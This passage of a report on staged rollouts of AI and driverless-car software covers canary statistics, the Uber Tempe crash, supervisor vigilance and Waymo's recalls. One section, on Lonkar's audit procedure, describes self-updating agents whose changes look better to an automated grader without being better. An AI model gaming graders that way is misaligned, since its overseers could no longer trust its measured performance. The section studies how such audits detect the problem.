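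A sequential test allows engineers to look as often as they like. Suppose the canary and control groups drive equal distances. If both versions are equally safe, each mishap is equally likely to occur in either group. If the new version has twice the mishap rate, two thirds of mishaps will occur in the canary group. The engineers keep a running score:

1. Start at 1.
2. After each canary mishap, multiply the score by 4/3, which is 2/3 divided by 1/2.
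3. After each control mishap, multiply it by 2/3, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2.
4. Stop the rollout if the score reaches 20.

After c canary mishaps and d control mishaps, the score is (4/3)ᶜ × (2/3)ᵈ. For example, 25 canary mishaps and 10 control mishaps give a score of 23, so the rollout stops.

If the new version is no worse than the old one, each mishap leaves the score the same or lower on average, so the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the engineers check it. If the score falls to 1/20, they can reject a doubled mishap rate with the same 5 percent limit on error, which supports a wider release.

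The test doesn't solve the shortage of data. If the new version has twice the mishap rate of the old one, the score takes about 55 mishaps on average to reach 20. If the old version has one mishap per million miles, that is about 18 million miles in each group. Engineers who plan a fixed number of looks at the data can instead divide the 5 percent among them, a method called alpha-spending.

Sequential tests correct only for repeated looks at the data, so other problems can still bias a comparison. Canary and control cars share roads. If a canary car brakes harshly and a control car behind it swerves and hits another vehicle, the crash counts against the old version. A dispatch system can also distort the comparison by giving the canary cars fewer difficult trips.

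A company can reduce this interference by giving the new version to whole cities or by switching the whole fleet between versions on different days. Either approach reduces the effective amount of data, because trips in the same city or on the same day share traffic and weather. If trips come in groups of 100 with a correlation of only 0.05 within each group, 10,000 trips provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

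Delayed outcomes tend to make the new version look better than it is. A tumour that a model misses today may not be discovered for a year. If a hospital compares one month of results from the new version with several years of results from the old one, it will know about most of the old version's misses and almost none of the new version's. It should compare patients scanned in the same period and follow both groups for the same length of time.

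A model can also change the data used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and 60 of them would develop it without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 cases. The records now show sepsis in only 20 of the patients, so the model seems to have raised 80 false alarms. A new version running silently could fail to flag the 40 patients whom treatment saved and be scored as correct on all 40. If developers retrain a model on these records, it may learn to treat real warning signs as harmless.

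To avoid this, a hospital can compare how patients fare in wards that use different versions. It could also withhold some alerts at random, but that is hard to justify when a missed case could be fatal.

### ICAN-Deploy: a constant fingerprint

The robot experiment by Qin and colleagues measures something different from the comparisons above. Their system, ICAN-Deploy, computes a robot's cryptographic fingerprint from six items, including the robot's instructions, its safety policies and an alphabetical list of capability names such as "grasp" and "place". It keeps the capabilities' version numbers in a separate table, so the fingerprint stays constant during a canary release.

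When engineers try version 1.1.0 of "grasp", the system checks the new version and replays recorded tasks in shadow mode. It then records the version as provisional and monitors it for 30 seconds. If the measurements are acceptable, the version becomes permanent. If they aren't, or if the monitoring program crashes, the system returns to version 1.0.0.

The fingerprint never changed in the 100 simulated cycles, but when the researchers included version numbers in the calculation, each cycle produced three different fingerprints. They also crashed the monitoring program in 50 further runs, and the system restored the old version every time.

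These are useful results about record-keeping and recovery, but they provide little evidence of how the arm behaves. The fingerprint stayed the same because the researchers had left the part that changed out of it. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and write that "identity invariance is not behavioural invariance". For example, a new version of "grasp" could squeeze much harder without changing the fingerprint.

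The canary stage included only five grasp requests per cycle. The system accepted all 500 requests as valid, but this doesn't show that the arm carried them out safely. The system also promotes a new version by default if the canary receives no requests.

Qin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that one certification can cover any later version, provided that the capability names and the other fingerprinted items stay the same. They make the reasonable practical argument that certifiers, insurers and regulators would otherwise have to process a million new fingerprints a week if a million robots each received a weekly update.

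But a certificate is based on evidence about what a system does. A predetermined change control plan can cover future versions of a medical device because regulators have reviewed the planned changes and tests. ICAN-Deploy checks new versions too, but the experiment doesn't show that these checks are strict enough to replace a new assessment. An inspector who saw only the constant fingerprint wouldn't know the software had changed. A safer arrangement would use one fingerprint for the robot and another for its exact software, and link the certificate to both.

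### Agents that adopt their own updates

An AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, can change its behaviour without retraining. It can rewrite its instructions, reorganise its memory or choose different tools. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a procedure for deciding which of these changes to keep:

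1. **Frozen candidate:** the agent proposes a change, and nobody may alter it during the assessment.
2. **Audit:** a separate service compares the candidate with the current version on new test cases that the agent has not seen. The candidate must improve on at least one chosen goal and must not lose more than a set amount on any protected ability.
3. **Fixed rules:** the service checks requirements such as data access and spending limits. A high test score can't make up for breaking one.
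4. **Canary:** the candidate runs with limited users, tools and permissions.
5. **Commitment:** if it meets criteria set in advance, it becomes the permanent version. Otherwise the old version returns.

The main statistical difficulty is that an update can make an agent's answers look better without improving them, for example by adopting a style that an automated grader prefers. Lonkar therefore scores a separate sample with a more trusted procedure, such as human reviewers who don't know which version they are grading. The audit subtracts the automated grader's estimated bias, plus a margin for chance, from the measured improvement.

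Suppose an update lowers performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grader overrates the change by 0.25. The audit then shows an apparent gain of 0.15. With 20,000 cases, the audit's margin for chance is about 0.02, which leaves a gain of 0.13. Lonkar's example requires a gain of 0.05, so the update would pass. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.25 and a further margin of about 0.04 from 0.13 gives −0.16, so the update would fail with this correction.

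Lonkar tested this calculation in 3,000 simulated campaigns of ten updates each. With a grader bias of 0.25, the uncorrected audit accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns, and the corrected audit accepted none. However, with only 5,000 cases in each sample, the corrected audit also rejected between a quarter and half of the good updates. When Lonkar deliberately used a sample that understated the grader's bias, the corrected audit accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

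An agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually pass an ordinary test by luck, so Lonkar's procedure also allows each successive candidate a smaller chance of error and keeps the total below 5 percent. Later audits therefore need more data. In one example, the first candidate needs about 85,000 observations for each measurement and the hundredth needs about 232,000. Few companies could collect that many human judgements for every small change to an agent's instructions.

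Small losses can also accumulate. If each update is allowed to be one point worse than the last, ten updates can lose ten points. Lonkar instead compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, so the total loss stays within one limit. If the company replaces the reference, it must test the new one against the old and add any permitted loss to the total.

Nobody has yet tested the procedure on a real agent. The simulation covers only the audit. The canary stage, permission limits and rollback are still proposals. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover the canary stage, for which Lonkar recommends sequential tests or fixed stopping limits. Lonkar also suggests shadow running or human approval for agents that can alter records or start other processes. Restoring an agent's old instructions doesn't undo actions such as sending an email, so the company has to identify irreversible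 actions before the canary begins.

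## Whether human supervisors catch a new version's errors

People do two jobs in a staged deployment. Supervisors, such as safety drivers, doctors who review a model's advice and remote operators who follow a vehicle on a screen, watch the new version act and step in when it goes wrong. Approvers, often a committee, look at the results of one stage and decide whether to begin the next. Supervisors and approvers tend to fail for different reasons, because a safety driver may have two seconds to act while a committee may have a week.

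### Attention and reaction times

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) defines takeover time as the time between a warning, or the start of an event that calls for a takeover, and the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives an average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 45 miles per hour travels about 180 feet in that time.

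This average can hide slow drivers, because each of the roughly 520 values behind it, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, is already the mean of one experimental condition. Suppose drivers in one condition average 2.7 seconds, but one in twenty needs six. If a hazard leaves four seconds, the average looks safe, but one driver in twenty still crashes. The review also found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when doing a demanding side task, and that response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

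In many of these experiments, drivers also get an alert when they need to take over. The supervisor of a new version often gets no alert, because software that has failed to recognise a pedestrian can't warn of the danger. The supervisor has to notice the error unaided, perhaps after hours without a problem.

Human supervisors are bad at catching a new version's errors. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, explain that partial automation puts drivers in monotonous situations with little to do, which weakens their response to threats. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events among the causes of declining vigilance, so the problem is worse when failures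 are rare.

A new version that makes fewer errors can still lead to more mishaps if the person supervising it becomes less attentive. Suppose the old version makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 hours and the safety driver catches 95 percent of them, which leaves an average of 0.5 mishaps. The new version makes only four in the same number of hours, but the driver has grown used to uneventful trips and catches 85 percent, which leaves 0.6.

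### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

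| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
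| 0.02 | | Starts to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason, and it relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. Uber also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

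The safety driver was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Visibility was not the main problem. When police later drove the same car slowly along the road at night, the officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. This is probably about 0.8 seconds too low, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, even though a braking car covers only half the distance it would cover at full speed in that time. An average takeover might have been just fast enough, but a slower driver could have hit her even while watching the road.

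The NTSB called the distraction of the driver in Uber's automated car a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and weak risk assessment among the contributing factors.

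### Can companies supervise better?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that Uber implemented it badly. The company filmed its drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while competitors such as Cruise used two. Better training, camera monitoring, two-person crews and remote assistance might all help.

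Training would probably not have prevented this crash, because a driver has to be watching the road to use what she has been taught about hazards. The safety driver had completed a course of at least three weeks, which taught drivers to scan for pedestrians and used motorised dummies on a closed track. Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience and lack of knowledge as factors.

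Camera monitoring addresses driver inattention more directly. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. If the chime had sounded three seconds into the driver's last glance away from the road, she would have had about 1.9 seconds to react before it was too late to stop, which is less than the average takeover time. But monitoring could have exposed her behaviour much earlier, because she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

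A second person can notice a hazard the first one missed, or see that the first is using a phone. If each person independently misses 10 percent of dangerous errors, both miss only 1 percent. But both can lose attention during the same quiet hour. If half of each person's misses come from such shared causes, the crew will miss at least 5 percent. Uber returned to two-person crews after the crash and made one person responsible only for watching the road and taking over. The NTSB said that this and the new cameras "begin" to address the problem. It gave no figures for how many more errors such a crew catches.

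Lower speeds may be more dependable than any of these measures. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. The Tempe car was about 243 feet from the point of impact when it came out of a curve with Herzberg in plain view. A driver at that distance has about 2.7 seconds to start braking at 45 miles per hour and about six seconds at 25.

Remote assistance suits cases where the vehicle can stop safely and wait, for example when it can't interpret a construction site. Remote assistance is a poor defence against sudden errors, given the takeover times in the 2025 review. A remote operator has to notice the problem on a screen, and the video and the command both take time to travel.

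Researchers are also looking for ways to keep drivers alert. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* reports an experiment that used brain recordings to study one of them. Better attention is encouraging, but a company planning a canary release needs to know how often a monitored driver misses a dangerous error. Neither the 2025 review's reaction times nor Uber's changes show this rate.

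### When an update makes experience misleading

An experienced supervisor learns where a system tends to fail and watches those cases more closely. An update can make this knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is 95 percent accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its replacement is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

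To test this effect, the researchers built an online game in which paid workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's advice or pay for a perfect answer at a price equal to the reward. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice lost 16 cents. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

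An update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some workers, the update added no new kinds of error; for example, Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin failed on objects it had previously got right. Workers in the first group did better after the update, but those in the second did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn its faults.

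The payments show how this can happen. Over 100 objects, a worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed would accept 80 correct answers and earn $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin makes 15 errors, 10 of them on objects where the worker has learned to trust its answers. If the worker keeps accepting answers for the same 80 objects, 70 will be correct and 10 wrong, and the worker will earn only $1.20.

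Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces such updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data scored better on all three tasks, but got wrong between 24 and 60 percent of the cases the earlier models had got right. These losses may be unusually high because models trained on 200 examples get many answers right by luck. The full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), proposes a training penalty for new errors, much like the remedies tested on image classifiers. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users.

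Direct replications of the game are hard to find, but a later experiment gave a milder result. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to match portraits from the American Civil War with help from an old or a new facial recognition model. The researchers chose the model at random for each of eight trials and didn't say which it was. Participants then judged whether the model had changed since the previous trial. They were right 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

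In the researchers' own tests, the new model found 76 percent of the correct matches and the old one found 54 percent. Participants identified 63 percent of the matches shown to them with the new model and 56 percent with the old one, and their precision hardly changed. The update therefore helped them slightly. But they switched between models at random and had little chance to learn either one's faults, so the experiment doesn't contradict the earlier result.

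Supervisors need time to adjust to the new version in a canary release. If a stage ends after two days, its results may reflect their confusion more than the new version's quality. Moving them back and forth between canary and control cars would add to the confusion. The company can brief them on known changes but not on regressions it hasn't found.

### What an intervention hides

When a safety driver or an automatic monitor intervenes, no one sees what the software would have done. A count of drivers' interventions therefore mixes prevented crashes with needless braking, and it also depends on how cautious the drivers are. If a company tells its drivers to take extra care with a new version, interventions will rise even if that version drives the same way as the old one.

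The mishap count includes only the errors that supervisors failed to catch. Suppose a fleet has two mishaps in 10 million supervised miles. If drivers catch 90 percent of dangerous errors, the software made about 20. If they catch 99 percent, it made about 200. The mishap count is the same in both cases and would differ only after the drivers were removed.

Engineers try to recover the missing outcome by simulation:

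1. They rebuild the scene from the car's sensor logs, up to the moment when the driver intervened.
2. They let the software continue driving the simulated car.
3. They model how the people and vehicles nearby would have moved.
4. They record whether a collision follows and how severe it is, then repeat the run with slightly different assumptions.

The third step is the weakest because the real pedestrian responded to a car that braked. Volvo ran such a replay for the NTSB to test whether its own braking system would have prevented the Tempe crash if Uber had left it on. In 20 simulations that varied Herzberg's speed and direction, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, then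 repeated the scene on a track with a dummy. The Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably, which makes the simulation much more credible.

Uber also replayed the crash with software from September 2018. The software detected the simulated Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the moment of the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had fixed a failure they already knew about, but is weak evidence about cases they hadn't studied.

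Replay also starts from the moments when a driver intervened, so engineers need another way to find near misses the driver didn't notice, such as searching the logs for small gaps between vehicles.

Even with good replays, a supervised driving record reflects the software and the driver together, so removing the driver changes the system, much as an update does. Removing the driver can also prevent some accidents. In one earlier incident, an Uber safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The confidence horizon from supervised miles therefore doesn't carry over to driving without a supervisor. This is a new stage, and California's permit system has a separate testing phase for it. A company has good reason to start it with a small fleet again.

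### Approving the next stage

Approvers work from incomplete records, often under pressure to continue the rollout. Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to explain away a bad result, but Google's experience shows that they aren't enough if engineers can ignore a FAIL verdict or retry until the release passes. Someone also needs the authority to stop the rollout, preferably a person with no stake in its schedule.

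According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also had to manage safety, without a background in it. Uber described the move from two safety drivers to one as an operational decision that let it run more test cars. A manager responsible for both operations and safety has an obvious reason to approve such a change.

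Nobody outside the company had to approve it either, because Arizona didn't require developers to apply before testing and the federal safety self-assessment was voluntary. The NTSB recommended that the state require developers to submit a plan for handling crashes and inattentive drivers, and have a group of experts review the plan before granting a permit.

After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of its development and testing teams, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. These changes are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. An accident report can show what was missing at a company that had a crash, but not how many companies with the same weaknesses had no crash, or how much an independent department reduces the risk.

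Experiments can test the narrower question of whether people recognise a harmful update when they see one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 laypeople to correct a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

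The choice of demonstration made a large difference. When an update made the agent worse overall, participants who saw both versions on the board where they had just given corrections chose correctly only 42 percent of the time. Those who saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 73 percent of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, so asking approvers whether they feel well informed is a poor check.

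A larger committee helps only if its members see useful evidence. If three people vote independently and each is right 73 percent of the time, the majority is right about 82 percent of the time. If each is right only 42 percent of the time, the majority is right about 38 percent of the time.

The researchers could pick the most revealing board because they knew the correct score for every run. A company approving driving software has no such score for most situations, but it can search its simulations for the cases where the two versions behave most differently and ask experts which behaviour is safer. Solomon and colleagues tested neither experts nor real products. Professional approvers might do better, though they would also face deadlines, which the participants did not.

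## What driverless-car fleets show: crash statistics and recalls

Waymo carries paying passengers in cars without drivers. Its fleet is a useful test of staged deployment because the company publishes its crash rates and must send NHTSA a dated account of what went wrong whenever it recalls its software. These accounts give Waymo's own explanations. A software recall usually doesn't require a garage visit, and a company may file it after fixing the cars. In both of the 2025 recalls described below, Waymo had updated every affected car before it filed.

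### How the services expand

Waymo usually enters a city in steps. Employees drive the cars manually to map the streets, then sit at the wheel while the software drives. Next, the cars carry employees with nobody at the wheel, then invited riders or people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities and describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads.

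Waymo also stages its service by type of road. It began driverless freeway trips with employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and opened them to the public in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that a year later Waymo allowed freeway driving only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

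In October 2020 Tesla gave a small group of customers a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which drives their cars on city streets while they supervise. A year later it began admitting owners with a perfect score on its own measure of careful driving. It then gradually lowered the required score, and in November 2022 it opened the test to everyone in North America who had bought the option. Admitting more careful drivers first protects the public, but it also means that a low mishap count among early users was weak evidence about the less careful owners admitted later. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars, invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat.

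### How new software reaches a running fleet

Waymo's recall filings give rollout dates for three software releases. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns cars that hit gates and chains. Waymo began to install the improved software on 7 November 2024 and reached the last car on 26 December, seven weeks later. Two urgent repairs went faster: the school bus fix described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) took 12 days, and the freeway fix in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) took 13.

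The school bus filing describes the rollout as incremental. None of the three filings gives the share of cars that received the software at each step, the length of any observation period, or the results that would have stopped the rollout. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Waymo compared the updated cars with a control group or simply installed the software gradually.

A slow rollout also leaves some cars on software with a known fault. The gates-and-chains filing mentions 16 collisions, none of which injured anyone. The last was on 11 December 2024, five weeks into the rollout, and the filing doesn't give the car's software version. A faster rollout might have prevented the collision if the car was still running the old version. It's also possible that the car had the new version and the fix was incomplete, since Waymo claimed only to have made such collisions much less likely.

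### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
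| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records in the same cities, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most.

Police never hear about many minor injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, so the correction doesn't explain most of the difference. Neither does chance, because 182 crashes are enough to put Waymo's true rate between about 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles.

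The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 percent fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes, 48 percent fewer than the predicted 169.

The comparison has other limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo has had much of its trouble this year. It also describes average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, which is an easier standard than the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules. Waymo doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them. When Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, they avoid some dangerous miles that people still drive.

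An independent study found a smaller reduction in crashes. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four markets combined, but a higher rate than they did in Austin. Waymo didn't open its Austin service to the public until March 2025, so that result probably rests on few miles. The study used a different measure and an earlier period, so its 68 percent figure doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure. Together, the two figures make it very likely that Waymo's cars, averaged over all their software versions, have fewer crashes on city streets than average human drivers.

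### One figure for many versions

Waymo's cumulative crash average is much less informative about the version on the road today. Waymo reported an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles in an earlier update and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and the figure was unchanged at 271 million. This stability is reassuring about the long run, but a bad new version would hardly have changed the average.

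Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If the software for the last two weeks of June had doubled the usual rate of injury crashes, there would have been about 11 in those weeks instead of 5, and the overall reduction relative to the human benchmark would still have rounded to 82 percent. If the rate had matched the human benchmark, which is more than five times Waymo's usual rate, there would have been about 30, and the overall reduction would have dropped only to 80 percent.

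Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives a figure for the months between them. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark through March 2026. By the end of June the difference had grown to 841, so the second quarter contributed 134. Allowing for rounding, this implies a reduction of between 80 and 86 percent for that quarter. Recent software as a whole was therefore about as good as what came before, assuming that Waymo didn't revise the data for earlier months. But one quarter can include several software versions, and the shortage of miles already described would make it hard to compare two of them.

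Regulators can act on a single crash before the totals change. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which opened an investigation. The crash is one of about 182 cases in the statistics, but investigators can examine whether the car should have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which a crash rate cannot show.

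### Fifty-one months of disengagements

Disengagements are far more common than injuries, so they can show a trend sooner. The 51 months of Waymo data that Zhao and colleagues analysed run from September 2014 to November 2018. Waymo's annual reports to the California DMV for those months give roughly these rates:

| Reporting period | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2015 | 1,200 |
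| December 2015 to November 2016 | 5,100 |
| December 2016 to November 2017 | 5,600 |
| December 2017 to November 2018 | 11,000 |

The distance between disengagements grew about ninefold while Waymo kept updating the software, but it hardly grew between the second and third periods. An annual average can't show whether the updates during that time did little or whether some helped and others did harm.

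The reported takeover rate depends on how cautious the safety drivers are, which takeovers the company decides it has to report, and where it tests. Moving to harder streets will probably bring more takeovers. Once the company removes the safety driver, requests for remote help and near misses in the logs have to replace this measure.

### The school bus recall

US drivers must generally stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Media reports prompted the first investigation, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes how it began. Most of the dates up to December come from the recall filing.

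| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the first affected release, which changes how the software predicts what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus whose stop arm is still out |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such cases and find the cause |
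| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the fix passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

According to Waymo, the August release introduced this regression because its new prediction method interacted badly with an older feature, which kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. That feature had done no harm at school buses before the release. With the new method, the software sometimes classified the stopped car as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. An engineer who checked only the new predictions might have found nothing wrong with them.

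The August release doesn't account for every illegal pass. Waymo's engineers were investigating an increase, which suggests that some cases came earlier, and others came after the fix.

#### Which stage could have caught it?

A canary release would probably have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 13 cases in 54 days across its whole fleet, or about one every four days: one on 22 September and 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. At that rate, a canary on 5 percent of the cars would have averaged one known case every 83 days. Over four weeks, roughly the time between the August release date and broad deployment, it would have had a 71 percent chance of producing none. The true number of illegal passes was probably higher, because not every pass leads to a citation, but uncited passes would have revealed the fault only if someone had noticed them.

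Shadow running suits this fault better because engineers can see the problem without the bus or anyone near it reacting to the new version. At each stopped bus, the old version would have kept the car still while the log recorded the new version's command to drive on. Waymo could also have replayed old recordings of school buses through the new software. Both methods would have depended on someone looking for disagreements between the versions at school buses, or on a search that ranked disagreements by danger.

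The rollout of the fix was also too short to confirm that it worked. If Waymo updated cars at a steady pace over those 12 days, the new software got about as much use as it would in six days of driving by the whole fleet. Even if the fix did nothing and cases continued at the earlier rate, there was about a 24 percent chance of no known cases in that much driving.

#### Why the incidents continued

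NHTSA found that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the November 2026 inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

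Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the period after the fix is much longer, so most incidents could have come after it even if it considerably reduced the rate. The incidents after the fix do show that it didn't end the problem.

At least one later incident had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car in Austin on 12 January stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash. The software had correctly stopped the car, and the violation resulted from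 a human check meant to make it safer, so a test of the new software alone would not have found the problem.

Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 illegal passes of school buses by January and that the passes continued after the recall. In response to the new inquiry, Waymo said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). If true, the lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement. Waymo received 12 citations within about seven weeks in autumn 2025, and at that rate it would have received about 30 in the four and a half months of school between March and the inquiry. However, the number of citations also depends on how many buses carry cameras and how often the police act on the recordings.

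### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo added restrictions that same day on driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and its Safety Board decided four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions were an interim measure, and a letter from NHTSA confirms that Waymo still had to develop the final remedy.

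The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so comparing old and new versions could not have exposed the fault, because both would have driven into the water. The fault would also have been unlikely to appear during a small first stage in a new city. If a city's faster roads flood on two separate days a year, a four-week stage has about a 14 percent chance of including one of those days, and a car would still have to reach one of those roads while it was flooded.

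Engineers can test for this deliberately, though, by flooding a lane on a closed course and checking whether the car stops, as long as they think to include faster roads. This testing belongs before the first public stage, because waiting for a flood could take years.

### Freeway construction zones

Failures in construction zones are less excusable because road crews often close freeway lanes. Waymo's July 2026 recall filing describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes, all on one day. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles and went back to March 2022.

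Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, then resumed it:

| Events | Waymo's response | Next reported events |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April: six cars in Phoenix | Restrictions, then better handling of known closures | 18 May: seven cars in the Bay Area |
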